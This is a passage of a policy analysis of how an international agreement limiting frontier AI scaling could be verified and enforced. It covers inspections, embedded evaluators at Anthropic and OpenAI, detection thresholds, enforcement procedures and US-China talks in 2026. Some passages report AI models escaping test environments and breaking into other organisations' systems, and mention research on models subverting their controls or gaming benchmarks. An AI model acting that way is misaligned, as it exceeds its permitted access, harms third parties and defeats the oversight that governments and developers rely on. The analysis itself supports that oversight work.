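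Inspectors therefore need access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) and the power to stop the run if they find something alarming. MIRI's rules provide for both. A frontier regime would need two more decisions, one before the developer's own staff and agents start using the model and another before customers do.

Permission to deploy can carry lasting conditions, such as monitoring for misuse, only if inspectors know where every copy of a model is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and watching that data centre closely. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up this control. Permission to publish should therefore require much stronger evidence of safety than permission to run a service that inspectors could later shut down.

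### Testing the right model with the right test

According to Scher and Thiergart, checking another country's evaluations is difficult because inspectors must be sure they are testing the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must be effective. If the chips are secure, Confidential Computing can help with the first two problems and can confirm that the code and weights match those from training or the deployed service.

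Checking that a model's weights match the approved version is not enough if the rest of the system has changed. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says an AI agent combines a model with other software, called a harness. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An approval that covered only the model could become outdated as soon as the developer improved the harness. Retesting after every software update would be impractical, so inspectors would probably have to test with the best harness they could get and leave a margin for later improvements.

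Better hardware would not make the tests more effective. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even after engineers solved the security problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still finds no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the benchmarks.

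### Why compute stands in for safety

Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case. They based their main analysis on training compute instead, because the field understood AI safety too poorly to make safety cases a workable example. Two hostile governments can at least agree on how to count operations. To approve a safety case, they would have to agree on what it must prove and whether the evidence is genuine and sufficient.

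Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what the parts of such a case might look like. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its staff are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

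Inspectors could check for subversion during internal use by searching the logs, if the logs were complete. Tests that fail to provoke subversion are only as convincing as the effort that went into them. It is harder still to check whether training rewards subversion, because that depends on how the model generalises from its training, which researchers cannot determine from the code alone. An inspector could therefore confirm that every document in a safety case was authentic and still have good reason to reject its conclusion.

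Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. This is a serious objection to any regime that would restart scaling soon based on safety cases. Until the evidence improves, compute limits remain useful for deciding which training runs need a safety case and for keeping each increase in scale small, so that a mistaken approval does less damage.

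Even cooperative reviewers with access to confidential data can disagree with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

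According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. If a treaty allowed training only while progress stayed below twice its earlier rate, this estimate could support either approval or refusal.

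### Research that leaves little trace

A better training method may begin as an idea and a small experiment, so inspectors who track chips and large runs can easily miss it. During a hold like the one MIRI proposes, any team trying to make general-purpose AI more capable is suspicious. After a restart, approved developers can legally employ such teams, so inspectors have to find forbidden projects among permitted ones.

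*Article IX* of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies mostly on people to check that its research restrictions are followed. In each state, a domestic agency would stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields so that they knew what the treaty restricted. International inspectors would interview and track researchers, concentrating on those who work or have worked on or near restricted topics. They would also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, which after a restart would include nearly every frontier developer.

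The number of people to watch might be manageable. In a 2025 interview that the draft cites, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could interview all of them several times a year. But a list of these people would miss newcomers and become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

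Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024's systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had removed the restriction.

The draft treaty also requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted methods. Researchers may lose a publication and a commercial advantage by reporting a discovery, and they are unlikely to be caught if they keep quiet. Offering them other work could reduce the temptation to conceal it. As a precedent, MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which offered peaceful work to scientists from the Soviet nuclear programme.

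Reporting discoveries could spread them. The domestic agency would pass the reports to an international research division, which in MIRI's later draft has staff from every member state. An American who reported a cheaper way to train models might therefore reveal it to Chinese officials.

MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers and gives them confidential ways to report, but violations are harder for them to recognise after a restart. An engineer who sees a huge training run during a hold knows something is wrong. After a restart, the same engineer may see a run that looks ordinary and not know that the regime approved a different dataset or a smaller model. Staff would need to see the terms of the approval, at least in confidence. Even then, a company could keep most of them from noticing a breach by dividing the work into small enough parts.

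### Evaluators already inside the companies

The closest existing practice is embedding outside researchers in AI companies as evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this confidential material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and EconoTimes reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

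OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments across the company | Anthropic decides what falls within preset categories for redaction |
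| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert controls; six people for four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on unreleased models |
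| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators have some independence. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's unredacted report.

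However, the assessors' access has considerable gaps. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the field has no standards yet for such work, and that the company expects to deepen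 the relationships over time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what this access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

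All these arrangements are voluntary, although *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation. A company that invites evaluators in probably wants a good relationship with them, and it can end the arrangement. Inspectors under a treaty would often meet people who had not chosen them and did not want them there.

### If the inspector works for a rival state

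Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An inspector from a rival state would report to a government that wants its own developers to move faster. METR's experience suggests that the evidence most useful for judging risk may overlap heavily with the secrets most useful to a competitor. The rival cannot check the safety case if the host removes those secrets, but it may use them to catch up if the host leaves them in.

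Guards may be able to stop an inspector from leaving with a model's weights, which take up a lot of storage, but the idea behind a better training method may fit in a sentence. The leading state has more to lose from such a leak. It could also make the agreement harder to enforce, because an undeclared project that learned a more efficient method would need fewer chips.

Some of what inspectors learn should be shared. Cotra wants companies to publish their safety practices in enough detail for competitors to reproduce them, which could eventually lead to common standards. A treaty could require developers to share safety methods while keeping capability methods secret, but fully describing how a model is aligned may also reveal much about how it is trained.

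An inspectorate would also attract spies and hackers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An international body with the training code and test results of both leading countries would be a far more valuable target. MIRI's draft would keep the details of model tests secret by default, but the body would still need to be able to protect them.

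The rules for access would also have to change. No suspicious government would accept inspections if the company being inspected chose the inspectors, approved the witnesses and ruled on its own redactions. The treaty would have to guarantee certain access in advance and send disputes about the rest to a joint panel that could see the unredacted evidence. The host state would still want the right to reject anyone it suspected of spying, perhaps only a limited number of times.

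Confidential computing may be enough to verify narrow claims, such as whether a model passed a test, but a safety case is harder to verify this way because inspectors need to follow its reasoning. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI evaluator, trusted by both states, that could examine everything and disclose only its verdict, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. Both governments would have to rely on one AI system when deciding whether to trust another. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the evaluator had done a good job, which is one of Cotra's main reasons for wanting the evidence to be public.

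An inspector may also refuse a safe run to hold a rival back. Under MIRI's rules, both the American and the Chinese inspector must approve, so each side can retaliate by refusing the other's next application. That should discourage unreasonable refusals while both states have large runs they want to start. The threat of retaliation works less well if one state has few chips and would lose little from a standstill. Written criteria, a deadline and a duty to give reasons would make unreasonable refusals easier to recognise, but while the science of safety cases is this unsettled, an inspector could usually find a plausible reason to refuse.

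## How reliable verification must be, and what follows a breach

An agreement that lets scaling resume once verification works needs a test for when verification is good enough. Inspectors will never catch every violation, so negotiators have to decide how reliably and how quickly inspectors must detect them. Both standards can be quantified, but the numbers depend heavily on what governments believe about AI.

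### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a government is considering a secret breach. If nobody detects it, the government gains G compared with keeping the agreement. If inspectors detect it, the government loses S, for example through sanctions and confiscated chips. With a chance of detection p, the breach is worth (1 − p) × G − p × S on average. That is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

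p > G ÷ (G + S)

Let S be 30. If the government expects to gain 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. Inspectors could miss almost three in four breaches and still deter the government. If it expects to gain 300, the chance of detection has to exceed 300 ÷ 330, or about 91 percent.

A government might expect the larger gain if it thought that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others permanently. Harsher penalties would help little, because the penalty would have to rise from 30 to 900 to bring the required chance back down to 25 percent, and a state that had won such an advantage might be able to ignore any penalty. But a government that fears its own superintelligence, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, has little or nothing to gain from a breach, so persuading leaders of the danger makes the inspectors' job easier.

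In Gan's game, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is fairly low. An unanswered breach is worth 0.7 more than keeping the agreement and a race is worth 1.5 less, so the required chance is 32 percent. But a government that cheated anyway would then succeed 68 percent of the time. Leaders sometimes miscalculate or put too much faith in their own secrecy, so this is a serious weakness if one success could be irreversible. Reducing the success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

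As Baker and colleagues argue, verification should be judged by its detection rate for the easiest way to cheat. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false training logs but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, they would fail even the 25 percent standard.

### Catching a breach in time

Detection is useful only if somebody can still act on it. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the start of a breach to a dangerous capability, and the second condition is

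time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The next table assumes that a state has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that the other parties need 14 days to respond.

| Danger begins at | Training time | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | None |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 15 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 9 months |

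Whether inspectors would detect a breach in time depends on how much training it takes to produce dangerous capabilities. A whistleblower who comes forward after three months would be in time only in the last case in the table. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is why they chose a low limit. The table counts only training time. Preparing data and testing methods would add time and might give inspectors more warning, unless the state had done that work before the agreement began.

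As the dangerous amount of computation falls, some verification measures stop working before others. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount at which a measure stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point first, and tracking new chips and monitoring declared facilities to remain workable for longer.

Declared facilities have a different weakness: a state could expel the inspectors and start training openly. If all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the largest known data centre worked at the assumed rate, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 hours. Everyone would know about the breach at once, but the response would have to be almost immediate. Consolidating chips in a few places helps because one switch can cut the power to a whole site, but only if the people near the switch are willing to use it. Scher and colleagues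 note that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they decided against this because it would also end most of the benefits of existing AI.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. In Gan's model, the world's computing power doubles every six months during a pause. A follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. One that waits two years needs only 5.7 months, although the capability gap is the same. If monitoring intensity stays the same, the chance of catching the breach in time falls from 32 to 17 percent.

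More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the agreement is worth. That happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its programme. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Near-equals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

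These dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself. If only reaching the final level first mattered, the follower's breach would fail in this model, because the leader would restart on schedule and still win. Even so, if chips keep accumulating during a hold, a response time that was short enough at the start may later be too long.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

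The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had numerical goals for detection. Its inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for its first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also aims to detect a loss within a set time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. This is about one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

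An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of chips in the same way. For example, if danger began at 10²⁵ FLOP and a response took two weeks, inspectors might aim to detect the loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents within 15 days. Governments could then test whether that goal was achievable.

The quantity would shrink over time. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. After three years, 370 chips could do the work of 10,000 if that number fell threefold a year, and ten chips could if it fell tenfold a year. The goal would have to change at least every year and might soon become too strict for any inspector to meet.

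Chips are also easier to misuse without leaving a gap in the accounts. A state that builds a bomb from declared plutonium has to remove the plutonium, so a later count will come up short. A chip can be used to train a forbidden model and then returned to permitted work without leaving its rack. The resulting model can be copied any number of times, whereas a stolen significant quantity of plutonium makes about one bomb. Nuclear goals are still a good model for how to write a standard, but AI inspectors would have to account for what the chips did as well as where they are.

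### When the alarm is false

A sensitive detector can produce so many false alarms that nobody knows which alarms to believe. If one of 1,000 data centres is cheating, a test that catches 95 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites will flag about 11 sites, each with only a 9 percent chance of being the one that is cheating. If a second test is equally good and its errors are independent, a site flagged by both has about a 90 percent chance of cheating.

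Punishing states after a single alarm would also weaken deterrence, because honest behaviour would no longer protect a state from punishment. If an honest state had a 20 percent chance of being punished by mistake, the chance of catching a real breach in the earlier example would have to rise from 25 to 40 percent to deter breaches.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest responding to ambiguous evidence with increasingly burdensome steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, as standing commissions did under nuclear treaties. They could then investigate one site or group of employees more closely, and later demand more intrusive access, perhaps including a direct look at the code. In an extreme case, they could require the operator to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The other parties might also impose a partial penalty, so that a state could not escape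 punishment for a serious violation by dividing it into many ambiguous ones.

This order makes sense when there is time to follow it. When breakout takes only days, inspectors may have to begin with the shutdown, so honest operators will sometimes lose a great deal of money. An agreement that compensated them for mistaken shutdowns would make inspectors less reluctant to order them.

### Proving that inspectors are ready

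Governments could find out how good the inspectors are before relying on them. Scher and colleagues outline a path to their proposed agreement in which the United States and China test ways of verifying chip use before the limits take effect. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teams that try to defeat the safeguards. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers a precedent. In 2014, although the treaty was not yet in force, the organisation preparing for it held a large mock inspection in Jordan, searching for signs of an imaginary nuclear test.

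In a trial for an AI agreement, each government might stage breaches on its own territory for the other's inspectors to find, such as an undeclared cluster or a disguised training run. The number of staged breaches needed depends on the detection rate that the deterrence condition requires. If inspectors caught three out of three, that would be good evidence that their detection rate was above 25 percent, since inspectors with a lower rate would do so less than 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, they would need to catch 32 out of 32 to show that the rate was above 91 percent, or 50 out of 51 if they missed one. The trials should also measure how long the whole response takes and include sites with no breach, to measure false alarms.

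Even a perfect score in the trials would leave some doubt, because a government that planned to cheat would keep its best hiding places out of them. The results would measure only how well inspectors perform against the methods each side was willing to reveal. Independent red teams could reduce this problem but not remove it. A certificate of readiness would also need an expiry date, because a detection time that was short enough last year can become too long as computing power grows and algorithms improve.

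If inspectors fail the trials, negotiators can narrow the rule instead of waiting for better technology. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin by limiting only what inspectors had shown they could find. Such an agreement would not overstate what can be verified, but it would not protect anyone from dangerous projects outside its limits.

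### From a suspicion to a ruling

MIRI's draft agreement sets out what happens when one state suspects another.

| Stage | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | The accused state must reply within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | All Council members must approve; access within 24 hours |
| Ruling | All Council members must agree; no deadline |
| Penalties | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, sanctions |
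| Last resort | Cyber or military action by any member |

Suppose American analysts spot unusual cooling equipment at a warehouse in a member state that has no seat on the Executive Council, and sales records suggest that about 10,000 chips are missing. The United States raises the matter with that state, the Council and the head of the technical body. If the explanation is poor, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council has approved the visit, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accused state and the United States must approve the inspectors. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

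If the accused state used all the time it was allowed and the Council decided instantly, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. By then the hidden chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's limit. But if danger began at 10²⁵ FLOP, the parties would still have about three weeks before the chips reached it. Scher and colleagues copied much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and they think even five days may be too long for AI.

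If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violating state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing a data centre. These are meant as a last resort, so except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes such action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or try to change the other state's government.

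### Judges in their own case

The procedure is weakest against the two states most able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, because each holds a veto on the Council. Neither could be inspected or ruled against without its own consent, and either could cancel an order to pause a training run.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting each of the two judge the other. Both run their own verification programmes, and the technical body has to give them everything it learns. A member also needs only credible evidence, not a prior ruling, to take a Protective Action, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But the review has the same flaw, since a Council member could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

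Without a neutral ruling, a dispute between the two powers may end only when one of them leaves the agreement. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. The treaty had lasted more than 30 years, so an agreement of this kind can be useful for a long time. But the treaty gave the United States no way to make Russia comply.

Majority voting would solve part of the problem. The alternative draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of its 15-member council approve a challenge inspection, so the other members could outvote an accused power. But as discussed earlier, neither the United States nor China is likely to accept majority voting on decisions about its own data centres.

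They might accept a different default for inspections alone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft cites that convention as its model but lets a single Council member block an inspection. A simple correction would be to give the United States and China each the right to demand a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's approval, perhaps ten of the 20. They might not use that right, though, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years.

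### Could enforcement start a war?

An agreement that authorises bombing may not make the world safer. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for using force against weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, a bombing campaign followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN inspectors. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous. The draft has members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but a country that was attacked would probably break that promise.

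False alarms add to the risk. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist, and evidence about a secret training run might be just as ambiguous.

MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project with or without a treaty. The agreement gives them inspections and a way to settle disputes before they use force. Scher and colleagues also argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one and lets the parties agree on limits to the use of force. This argument is fairly persuasive for small states, which would know what to expect and could not easily fight back, but much less so for nuclear powers, whose threats to bomb each other's data centres may be hard to believe.

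The injured state can also respond peacefully by restarting its own AI programme, the only punishment in Gan's game. This threat is credible if the state would rather race than stay paused while its rival advances, as it would with Gan's usual payoffs. But when Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in an immediate race at 80 percent, the leader prefers to wait, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the usual cost of monitoring, the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

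The governments that fear AI most have the greatest need for an agreement, but they may find it hard to threaten believably that they will respond to a breach by racing. If they cannot believably threaten war either, they need a way to stop the violator's chips without an attack. Scher and colleagues mention three possibilities: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several states to keep running, and important data centres built in third countries that could seize them. None is part of their draft. Each would make a breach much less attractive but would also give a rival or a hacker a new way to cripple a country's AI industry.

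### Leaving the agreement and losing permission

Instead of cheating, a state can openly withdraw under MIRI's draft if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it has to help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or let inspectors make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be the target of Protective Actions.

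Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict. The terms prevent a state from building up its chips as a member and then leaving with them. But a government that believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to surrender hardware it thinks it needs. North Korea, for example, kept developing nuclear weapons after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite UN sanctions. If a large state refused to cooperate, its notice of withdrawal would serve mainly as a warning. The others would have a year to prepare only if the departing state kept to the limits until the year was up.

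Once scaling has resumed, governments also need a way to withdraw permission from a developer without ending the whole agreement. The draft already has some of the tools, including orders to pause a class of training runs, temporary emergency limits and the shutdown of chips that inspectors cannot verify. The main obstacle is again the veto, because the developer's host state could cancel the pause or refuse to extend the emergency limits.

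If permission to train expired unless both states renewed it, a veto would halt training instead of protecting it. Suppose a developer has permission for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but inspectors from both countries must renew it after every 10²⁵ FLOP, or about every three days. If one side suspects a breach, it can decline to renew, and the chips stop unless the other side resolves the doubt. Either state could abuse this power to hold its rival back, so the agreement might require a state that refuses renewal to pause its own comparable runs until a joint technical panel has examined the evidence. Applying the renewal rule only to training would let hospitals and other users keep running existing models during a dispute.

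Revoking a developer's permission does not undo what it gained from the violation. The draft's list of penalties includes giving up hardware but does not mention the weights of a model trained in violation of the rules. An agreement for resumed scaling would have to require the developer to delete or lock away those weights and stop using the model for research. Since inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained, they would probably have to hold the violator to lower limits and closer monitoring well after the illegal run had stopped.

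## What the United States and China have agreed to and refused

No hold on scaling could work without both the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026. They agreed on no limits to scaling, but they agreed on some smaller measures, partly in writing and partly only in conversation. How close these measures come to the agreements that MIRI and others have drafted depends on whether they are legally binding, whether they limit scaling, whether the other side can verify them, and whether they set out what happens after a breach.

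### The record before September 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from June 2026, describes that affirmation as still the only concrete understanding the two countries have reached on AI.

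The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue, given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

The Trump administration opposes international rules for AI on principle. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted by Common Dreams). The United States nevertheless joined China and 84 other countries in endorsing a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

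In May, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Shortly beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

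Both governments put the results in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next round in November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), uses nearly the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

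The White House said both sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese list does not include it. The difference matters little for a dialogue, but a treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition that separates systems far beyond human ability from the ordinary chatbots that the White House now calls by the same name.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July. American officials could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them, because neither government has promised the other access to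 its companies' logs.

Lonergan concludes that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

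### Trump turns to the companies

Trump's public statements were less cooperative than the summit documents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted during Xi's visit that Trump was publicly rejecting the guardrails officials were discussing. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such calls despite progress at the summit. His statements did not cancel the dialogue or the channel, which suggests that he was willing to talk about accidents but not to develop joint safety rules.

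Trump relied on American companies instead. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

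The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
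3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed similar escapes.

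The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

It is reasonable to prefer such an accord to waiting for an international agreement, because companies can start on it immediately, no foreign government can veto it, and it covers the developers responsible for the recent incidents. But no Chinese company signed it, and it does not cap training or require anyone to stop. The auditors report their findings only to each company's own board, so rivals in either country would have little more reason to hold back than before. The government could also pursue both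 kinds of agreement at once. Outside audits at home would be useful practice for an international regime, especially if Congress made them compulsory and gave inspectors access to the results.

### Shenzhen, in speech and in writing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China published an official summary of the talks, and Bessent gave an American account on television the next day. The two accounts have little in common on AI.

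| Point | Who made it | In China's written summary? |
|---|---|---|
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi | Yes, as Xi's view |
| The countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Trump | Yes, as Trump's view |
| The countries will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" | Both | Yes, as an agreement |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, describing an agreement | No |
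| AI needs some shared guardrails | Trump, describing an agreement | No |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes the first point. Only the longer Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Yang and Wang (2026), includes Trump's remark about cooperation. Of these points, the summary presents only the action plan as agreed by both sides, and it does not connect the plan with AI.

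Bessent described the military understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but gave two versions of it in the same interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Neither of China's published summaries mentions such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Even a clear text would be hard to verify, because neither army is likely to show the other how it makes decisions. It also would not restrict the training of new models.

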